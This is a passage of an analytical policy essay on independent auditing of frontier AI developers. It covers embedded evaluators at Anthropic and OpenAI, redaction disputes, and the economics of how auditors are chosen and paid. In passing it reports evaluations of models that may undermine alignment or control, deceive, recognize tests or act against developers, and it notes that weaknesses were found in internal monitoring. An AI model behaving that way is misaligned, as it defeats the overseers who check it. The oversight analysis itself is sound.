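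Political change has already disrupted the American center. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST, the center's parent agency, took over as acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). MeriTalk reported that the center had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

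In October, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but extra money would help much less if the public can't trust the results.

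Private testing is open to political abuse too. Hart and colleagues show that a corrupt politician may privatize a service that the state should run, because a company will pay a larger bribe for a valuable contract than an employee will for an insecure job. A politician who wants to reward supporters with public jobs instead keeps too much work inside government. With AI, the larger danger is probably lobbying by rich companies, which can influence a public tester's budget or a private auditor's license.

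Concentration of power is harder to fix. The SAFE AI Act draft would let the center limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities, and would let the Commerce Secretary, who is responsible for the center, block their release. An administration could use those powers to punish developers that had criticized it or favor those that had not. Its officials would also learn which unreleased models were best at hacking, and might want to use them. Licensed private auditors would reduce these dangers only a little if the same administration could revoke their licenses. Independent courts, fixed terms for the center's director and a duty to publish reasons for decisions would reduce them more.

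A public tester may also depend on developers as much as a private one does. Under the May 2026 agreements, developers "may" provide models with fewer safeguards for national security tests, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Those versions let testers see what a model could do if someone got around its safeguards. An evaluator has a reason to avoid annoying a developer that can decline to provide them. Stein and colleagues want the law to guarantee access, which would largely remove this problem. A law could give licensed private auditors the same right, so the need for access is more a reason to give testers legal powers than to make them public employees.

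### Public money and private testers

The public-goods argument implies that someone other than the developer should pay for part of the testing, but not that civil servants should do it. In Hart and colleagues' model, the government pays in every case, and the choice of provider depends on shortcuts and incentives. Funding and delivery can combine in four ways.

| | Government employees test | Private employees test |
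|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers pay | CAISSI tests a model under its own budget | A government gives a grant to a nonprofit such as METR |
| Developers pay | A public agency charges a fee for review, as in drug approval | A developer hires an auditor |

Taxpayers get the most from a grant or contract when it buys work that nobody else would fund, because public money can otherwise displace private money. They also need someone in government who can judge the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would separate the funding from both the developers and the testing.

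Even a small agency could divide its budget between its own staff and private contractors. With $10 million, CAISSI could spend $4 million on 16 employees to run the weapons tests and repeat some of the contractors' work, and $6 million on contractors for benchmarks and governance audits. The employees would need to be skilled enough to notice when a contractor's work was superficial, and the agency would have to pay them enough to stay.

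## How much outside oversight AI developers receive now

METR, a private evaluator, has $71 million in commitments from donors, which is close to the annual budget of the British government's institute and about seven times that of the American one. But donors may pay this over several years, so it isn't an annual budget. METR also plans to spend some of it on general research, such as studying what AI systems can do on their own.

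### Money and staff

If each employee costs $250,000 a year, as in the estimate for the government institutes, $71 million would pay for 284 people for a year. Even the deepest assessments use far fewer people. METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is just over half a year of one person's work, or roughly $130,000. Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for deceptive behavior in AI models, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that is two years of one person's work, or about $500,000.

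These estimates leave out computing, which the developers provide, and the years of research behind the tests. Even so, METR's commitments could cover the staff costs of more than 500 studies like the one at Anthropic. METR couldn't carry out nearly that many, because few people have the skills and developers would have to grant access. Money therefore seems less of an obstacle for METR than access, though that may not be true of smaller evaluators.

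Developers could afford more outside oversight. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion, about 70 times METR's commitments. That was a possible price for a whole company, not an oversight budget, and Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

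METR's work is also concentrated on a few developers. Between March and early November 2026, it published nine checks that each covered one company's models, risk reports or internal systems, seven on Anthropic and two on OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier joint pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. Other evaluators may look more closely at Google and Meta. But when participation is voluntary, the most oversight may not go to the companies that need it most.

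### Counting the wider market

The British government's count of 524 AI assurance companies gives a very different impression of the field's size. Together they contribute £1.01 billion, an average of about £1.9 million each. But the count covers many kinds of service. One company might help a bank write a policy on using chatbots, another might test hiring software for bias, and a third might try to get past a model's safeguards. If 100 more companies started selling policy reviews, the count would rise by 19% with no increase in testing for dangerous abilities.

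A company's contribution to the economy also depends on what its customers pay. If an evaluator finds a fault that could have hurt a million people, the official figure will include the evaluator's fee but not the harm prevented. The figure is therefore useful for judging how many jobs and sales the industry supports, but not whether the industry is big enough.

Counting evaluations of particular models comes closer to measuring oversight of the leading developers. The 75 system cards described earlier contained about 166 evaluations that developers hadn't run themselves, or just over two per card. But an evaluation might be an afternoon with a standard set of questions or a month of attempts to make a model misbehave, so this count doesn't measure how thorough the evaluations were.

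### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their grades of audit depth AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They published the scale in January 2026, before that autumn's agreements between evaluators and developers.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses one system | The peak of current practice |
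| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines more of the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and looks across the company's systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that an automated monitor tracks everything its AI agents do inside the company. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the developer's description of the monitor and test it on records the developer selected. At AAL-2, the auditor could choose other records, interview engineers and ask which agents the monitor misses. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to establish that the company wasn't hiding any agents, which is much harder because it requires evidence about things nobody has shown the auditor.

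Most outside assessments in early 2026 didn't reach the first level. According to Brundage and colleagues, most assessors used only public information and products. They often couldn't tell the exact conditions under which a developer had run a test, or whether it had softened or withheld a bad result.

An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true. Without such a rule, a company could keep advertising a deep audit of a system it had since replaced.

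### Limits on access and time

According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers have restricted outside evaluators' access to model details and to information about the models' effects on society, and have demanded results on "razor-thin" timelines.

A short deadline makes a clean result much less informative. Suppose half of all models have a certain hidden fault, and an evaluator examining a faulty model has a 5% chance of finding the fault each day. After five days, the evaluator would have found the fault in only 23% of faulty models, so a clean result lowers the chance that a model is faulty from 50% to 44%. After 60 days, the evaluator would have found it in 95% of faulty models, and a clean result lowers the chance to 4%. Readers may give these two results the same weight if evaluators report only that they "found no fault."

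Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst risks could arise then. Many risks depend on the developer's procedures as much as on the model. And a model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo also says that tests of the final version could not have caught a recent incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

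Some evaluators received early versions of models before 2026. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. The assessors included the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of abilities including deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. Working inside a developer's offices, however, gives evaluators more chance to see how the company trains and uses its models.

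Apollo has an interest in this argument because it sells evaluations and wants to work inside developers. But its first two reasons don't depend on who does the work. Testing a finished model can't show whether the developer's staff ignored a warning three months earlier.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like" access. Kalkar and colleagues attribute these promises to public and political pressure. Both companies also signed the White House accord on AI that month.

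Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving this access to a team from METR (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Anthropic has given the team's six members company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

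| Assessor and developer | What it examines | Who will see the results |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | The public, after any redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them | The public, after any redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | The public, after any redactions |
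| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect bad behavior such as deception | The public, for released models only; a board committee sees everything |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training, by analyzing models' internal workings | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI gives the assessors less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the program as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

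Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also examine some of OpenAI's internal tests and many records of earlier training and testing. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. The two organizations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

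METR can choose its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, the assessment will look for failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed. This run is a sensible place to start because it is OpenAI's largest, but if a different run used a badly designed reward, METR might never see the problem. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the company's monitoring.

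Goodfire's work is the least like an audit, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work for OpenAI. The public can still benefit if Goodfire helps OpenAI make its models safer. But a service meant mainly to help the developer's own researchers probably shouldn't count as an independent check.

Anthropic also works with Accenture and with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and it has been in early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Accenture might therefore add many staff to Anthropic's outside assessments but little public information. Kalkar and colleagues describe the Accenture partnership as a full-service evaluation practice, so Accenture's work could be much broader than METR's even if outsiders see less of it.

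Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's program as a voluntary step that involves credible evaluators, but he thinks it does not fulfill Altman's promise. Both judgments seem right, because the agreements give evaluators more information than most had in January, but OpenAI still decides what most of them can examine.

### What evaluators can publish

METR will publish the results of its assessments at Anthropic. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto publication, but it can redact non-public information. METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and say whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted information.

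Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that right essential to the agreement. Apollo will publish two reports on OpenAI. According to a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for removals just because a finding is unfavorable.

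Under another rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was off for two weeks, for example, and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over one of the main advantages of working in its offices, which is talking to its staff.

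Transluce controls what its report says, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce discovers that an unreleased model is deceptive, it will tell the committee but can't tell the public. This is a serious restriction, given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks arise before release. The published results could also be misleadingly reassuring if released models behave better than internal ones.

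The right to report a redaction has some value even when the redacted evidence stays secret. If a developer removed the evidence for every bad finding, readers would see many complaints about redactions and could suspect it of hiding problems. But the right works poorly if every report has many redactions, because readers then can't tell whether a redaction hides an ordinary trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

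### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. They guessed, with what they called substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

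The main evidence was a combined index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, its estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to standard tests less than other developers do. The estimate therefore depends partly on how METR analyzed the data, as well as on how much data it saw.

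Access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic published and what it thought privately. In August, the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that number but gave readers much less idea of how close the company was to two.

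In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR included a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

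Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated December 4, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report or the missing information, which she described as commercially sensitive and potentially useful to other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

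Redactions mattered less in METR's pilot with four developers earlier in the year, where they removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. The subject may explain the difference. A company can usually discuss how it supervises its AI agents without revealing how it trains better models, but anyone studying why its research is accelerating has to examine the information that rivals want.

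### Whether this is too little

A few people spend a few weeks or months at companies whose products hundreds of millions of people use. These figures alone don't establish that developers get too little outside oversight, because a small sector can be the right size if one more assessment would find nothing useful.

Reviews in which evaluators get more access provide better evidence. Before the autumn agreements, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument partly relied on a survey of how employees used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no." It judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of METR's own tests. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report after the review.

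A METR employee and a colleague from another nonprofit also found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring after three weeks of testing.

In these cases, outside assessors were still finding things the developers had missed or hadn't made public. They would probably have found much less if they had been repeating work the developers had already done well. The findings don't show how much harm the assessments prevented, and METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk in both reviews.

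A rough calculation can show how much an assessment needs to achieve. Let C be its full cost, H the harm from a catastrophe and Δp the amount by which the assessment lowers the chance of that catastrophe. Ignoring its other benefits, it is worth doing if

Δp × H > C

An assessment that costs $1 million, including computing and the developer's staff time, would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe causing $1 trillion of harm by more than one in a million. That reduction seems easy to achieve with the first serious look at how a leading developer controls its AI agents, but much harder with the fifth review of the same document, which may find only minor errors. The case for more oversight is therefore probably stronger for developers that have had little of it than for Anthropic, at least on subjects METR has already examined.

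Six more evaluators running standard tests on released models might find almost nothing, while one with access to training records could find a serious fault. The evidence that developers restrict access and time is therefore more worrying than the small number of evaluators. It suggests that current evaluators could accomplish more without much extra money.

It is harder to tell whether developers disclose too little. Publishing all of METR's evidence would let others check its work, but it could help rival developers speed up, which would harm the public if faster progress is dangerous. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would be dangerous to publish and how much would only cost the company money. A second evaluator or a government institute could read the full evidence and state publicly whether it supports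 METR's conclusions. That would provide much of the missing verification without publishing anything a rival could use.

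## How the choice and payment of auditors affects what they report

A second evaluator's opinion of METR's evidence would be more convincing if Anthropic had no say in choosing that evaluator. In most industries, the audited company picks and pays its own auditor, which is known as auditee-pays. An auditor that finds a problem has to report it to the same company that decides whether to hire it again.

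Suppose an audit firm has five clients and expects to earn $1 million in future profit from each. One of them has a serious fault. If the firm reports it, there is a 40% chance that the client will go elsewhere, which costs the firm $400,000 on average. A superficial audit that finds nothing would also save $300,000 of work. The firm therefore gains $700,000 by not looking hard. If getting caught would cost it all five clients, honest work pays only if the chance of getting caught is above 14%. In general, it pays if

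d > (s + pv)/(Nv)

where d is the chance of getting caught, s is the saving from superficial work, p is the chance that a bad report loses the client, v is the future profit from each client and N is the number of clients.

Shopping for an auditor makes clean reports less reliable, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose half of all models have a dangerous fault, and a competent auditor finds it 70% of the time. If each developer commissions one audit and publishes the result, a model with a clean report has a 23% chance of being faulty. If each developer commissions three audits and publishes only the most favorable one, the chance rises to 40%.

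Something similar happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Kalkar and colleagues recount that banks would go to another agency if the first didn't give a package of loans the top rating. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found direct evidence of this among ordinary corporate bonds. New bonds were more likely to have ratings from agencies that tended to favor the company, and companies often delayed less favorable ratings until after they had sold the bond. These effects were strongest for complex bonds. Investors partly recognized the bias and demanded higher interest, but most users of an AI model have much less reason than a bond investor to study who wrote an audit report.

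The main American proposals for licensed auditors would leave this incentive in place. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers under both the FRONTIER Act and Connecticut's pilot.

### How much a certifier chooses to disclose

An auditor can also measure accurately but publish very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a certifier that can discover a product's quality and decides in advance how much to tell buyers. He found that, in a broad class of cases, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard.

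Suppose the quality of AI products is spread evenly between 0 and 10. Each seller knows its own product's quality, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. Testing costs the certifier nothing. If the certifier publishes every score and charges everyone the same fee, it earns the most by charging 2.5. Sellers whose products are above 5 pay the fee, the others sell without a certificate for 2.5, and the certifier earns an average of 1.25 per seller.

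The certifier can earn almost four times as much by setting a standard so low that everyone passes. If buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, every seller needs one. Certified products all sell for 5, the average quality, and the certifier can charge nearly that much. Sellers of the worst products gladly pay because the certificate hides how bad they are. Even sellers of the best products pay, since they have no better way to keep buyers from assuming their products are worthless.

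If a rival offers to publish exact scores for a fee of 1, a seller with quality 9 switches because it can keep 8 instead of almost nothing. As the best sellers leave, the average quality of those who remain falls, so the next best have a reason to leave too. Lizzeri shows that competition can lead to full disclosure.

If product quality is fixed, a vague certificate mostly changes who gets the money. It matters more when sellers can improve their products, because a developer that would get the same certificate for a barely acceptable model as for a very safe one has little reason to make its model safer. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that some disclosure is then necessary to give producers an incentive to improve quality. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier raises quality in such a market, but not to the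 level it would reach if buyers had full information.

The encouraging result about competition depends on buyers knowing what each certificate means, so that the seller of a good product wants a strict certifier. It doesn't hold if buyers can't tell strict certifiers from lenient ones, or if the people whom strictness protects aren't the buyers. Both problems are common in AI, and both occur in the markets where economists have measured what auditors do.

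### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid.

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an audit every year. The factory hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator. The rules included several safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, the regulator could strike them off for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees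 (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that the researchers identified as subject to this type of audit. They randomly put 233 under a new system and left 240 under the old one. Plants under the new system had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which never competed to audit these plants, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat visits earned 52,500 rupees per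 audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise repeat visits to a sample of plants under the old system. For particles in boiler smoke, only 7% of the auditors' readings were above the legal limit, compared with 59% of the colleges' readings. A narrow band just below the limit contained 73% of the auditors' readings but only 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as complying.

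The new system mainly made auditors report more honestly. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Fifteen firms worked under both systems in the second year, and the same firm reported more violations at plants under the new system, so the fall wasn't due to better auditors taking part. The number of audits didn't rise much either. About 70% of plants under the new system submitted a report each year, compared with 74% and then 64% under the old one.

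About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The estimated average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

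Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effects could fade after two years, for instance if auditors and the people checking them began to collude.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, higher fees or repeat visits. But when accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, after allowing for trends, which suggests accuracy pay had an effect of its own. The researchers introduced it at all these plants at once, though, so something else might have changed at the same time. There is weaker evidence that the visits mattered, because firms that had recently had a surprise visit at an old-system plant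 also reported more accurately at old-system plants.

The parts of the reform probably reinforced each other. An auditor that is paid more but not checked can keep the money without doing better audits, and a factory that can still choose its auditor will look for one with a reputation for leniency. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for adopting all the parts together, but weak evidence for adopting only the cheapest one.

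### Bond ratings and vehicle inspections

Three studies of other markets examine payment and competition separately. None is an experiment, so each has to rule out other explanations for its results.

In 1974, the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched from charging investors for its bond ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, but afterward they rose by about 20% of a rating category, to the same level as Moody's. The increase saved the average issuer around $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars. Because the study used Moody's as a benchmark, a general change in the bond market can't explain the rise.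 S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating.

Although payment by issuers seems to have made ratings more favorable, it didn't necessarily make them less accurate or useful. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies that charged issuers became better at predicting defaults than those that charged investors. One possible reason is that companies give more information to an agency they pay.

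Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but grew much faster in some industries than others. Where Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting defaults. In one analysis, companies with low "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with higher "investment-grade" ratings when competition was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

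Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were already getting worse for some other reason. But Becker and Milbourn found that its growth in an industry wasn't related to borrowing or profits there, and they got similar results when they used only its 1995 market share to predict its later share. Other economists have since found no relationship between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries, so the claim that competition inflated ratings is in some doubt, though the finding about predicting defaults is separate.

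One explanation Becker and Milbourn offer is that competition reduced the future profits that gave rating agencies a reason to protect their reputations. Competition among licensed AI auditors could do the same. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than who paid for them did. When a good rating lets a bank hold less capital, the bank wants the rating even if it contains no information. An AI certificate that brought legal protection could create the same incentive.

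Vehicle emissions tests resemble AI safety tests in that the customers want to pass, while honest testing mostly benefits other people, who breathe the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) analyzed 28,001,355 emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of vehicles and were more likely to lose customers whom they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, made facilities more lenient, but by less each time. New facilities were more lenient than established ones.

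Different areas may have different cars, so Bennett and colleagues used a change in testing technology to check their explanation. Cars built before 1996 were given a tailpipe test that mechanics can easily manipulate, even by substituting another car. From 2004, newer cars were given a computerized test that is harder to fake. Competition increased leniency more for cars whose results were easier to manipulate, as one would expect if facilities were cheating to keep customers.

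These inspectors couldn't compete freely on price, so they competed on leniency. A fixed fee therefore doesn't protect quality if customers can still choose who does the test. Pressure from regulators can reduce the problem. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that DBRS, a smaller agency that rates government debt, was relatively lenient, but that closer regulation made agencies less likely to inflate ratings to win business.

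### Terms for an AI audit

The most important term of an audit is probably who selects the auditor, because a client that can't dismiss its auditor has less leverage over it. But assigning auditors at random works only if they can all do the job, and an evaluator that specializes in biological weapons might be useless at checking a developer's computer security. Kalkar and colleagues would have a committee choose among qualified bidders. The developer could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest or missing qualifications, but it couldn't pick the replacement. If developers still choose their auditors, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop for an auditor willing to accept weaker ones. Auditors would also define their own criteria for success instead of confirming those the developer had chosen.

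Where audits are voluntary, assigning auditors instead of letting developers choose them could make audits better but less common. A developer might pay $500,000 for an audit from a firm it expects to be lenient, but nothing for one from a firm it doesn't know. In Gujarat, the law already required audits, so plants under the new system couldn't legally skip them.

Auditors' fees should not depend on whether the developer passes, a rule California has adopted for its designated organizations. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid paying auditors more for finding more failures, a kind of bounty that did badly in Bova's model. They would instead pay auditors for completing milestones, such as collecting the data and delivering evidence that others can inspect. This gives auditors a reason to finish the planned work, but not to investigate unexpected results.

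A drawback of flat fees is that they can lead a certifier to disclose less. In the example with qualities from 0 to 10, a certifier that could charge each seller its exact score would publish every score and earn an average of 5. With a flat fee, it had to hide the scores to earn that much. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, prove more generally that a profit-maximizing certifier restricted to flat fees makes the market less transparent. This is a reason for any law that requires a flat fee to also specify what the auditor must publish. It isn't an argument for letting auditors charge more for good results, because the model assumes that the certifier reports honestly.

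*Is there a relationship benefit in credit ratings* (2011) examined 1,263 American companies that S&P had rated for at least three years in a row between 1986 and 2005. Companies with longer relationships with S&P had better ratings, even after accounting for other differences between them. The agency may learn reassuring things about a company over time, or the company may learn how to influence the agency. Rotating auditors isn't enough on its own to prevent false reports, because auditors in Gujarat still filed them when the state already had a three-year limit on how long they could work for the same company.

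Suppose an evaluator needs 30 days to learn how a developer works. Over six years of annual audits, six different evaluators would spend 180 days learning, while one would spend 30. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than one year where auditors need a lot of time to learn about a client, as in financial auditing. For AI, a fixed term with no renewal seems best, because the developer couldn't fire the evaluator early or reward it with another term.

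The auditor could still hope for other business from the client. Vehicle inspectors in New York often earned far more from repairs than from inspections, and Bennett and colleagues describe facilities as trading passing results for years of repair work. An AI auditor could similarly charge $200,000 for an audit and $2 million for advice on fixing what it found. Kalkar and colleagues would stop auditors from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess, by analogy with Sarbanes-Oxley's limits on financial auditors. The auditor could still describe a fault in enough detail for someone else to fix it. Jobs are another reward, so Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction, and disclosure of all financial relationships.

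Publication rights can prevent a developer from hiding bad results. In the earlier example, an honest auditor missed a dangerous fault 30% of the time, so a developer that could choose among three audits had a 66% chance of getting at least one clean report for a faulty model. If the developer had to register each audit in advance and publish all three results, the chance that every report was clean would be less than 3%, assuming that the auditors' mistakes were independent. Commissioning more audits would then make the fault more likely to be disclosed.

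A developer can also avoid a bad result by withholding evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would let an auditor give "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding, so that a developer couldn't pass by refusing to share records. Redactions after the audit also need limits. Current agreements let evaluators say that a developer removed something, but the developer generally decides what counts as confidential. A better contract would list the categories of information the developer can redact, set a deadline and send disputes to a third party. The developer should still get a chance to correct factual errors before publication, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, because an evaluator can easily misunderstand a complicated system.

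Repeat testing makes the other terms easier to enforce. Kalkar and colleagues would review some audits chosen at random, some with especially serious consequences and some that had attracted credible complaints. Random selection matters because auditors who could predict which audits would be checked could be careful only on those. For AI, the developer would also have to keep a copy of the exact version the first auditor examined, or it could blame any difference in results on an update.

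### Pooled funds, levies and payment by users

Kalkar and colleagues would combine most of these terms in one system. A law would require developers to pay into a fund on a sliding scale, and businesses that use AI would contribute later as the system expanded. An administrator independent of both developers and auditors would invite auditors to submit plans, reject the technically inadequate ones, and compare the prices of the rest. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating audits and responding to incidents, which neither the developers nor the original auditors could veto.

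When developers pay auditors directly, an auditor that wants more work has to satisfy developers. Under the fund, it would instead need a good record with the administrator. This is an improvement only if the administrator can recognize good work. If the administrator mainly judges auditors on whether they finish on time, they will prioritize meeting deadlines. Developers would still have a reason to influence the result, because they would lose sales if they failed, even though they pay the same amount into the fund either way.

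A levy, or compulsory charge, doesn't necessarily remove the auditor's conflict of interest. American public companies pay fees to support the board that oversees their auditors, but they still hire and pay the auditors themselves. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to have a review by a "skilled person." The firm pays, and either the firm or the regulator chooses the reviewer.

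| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Main weakness |
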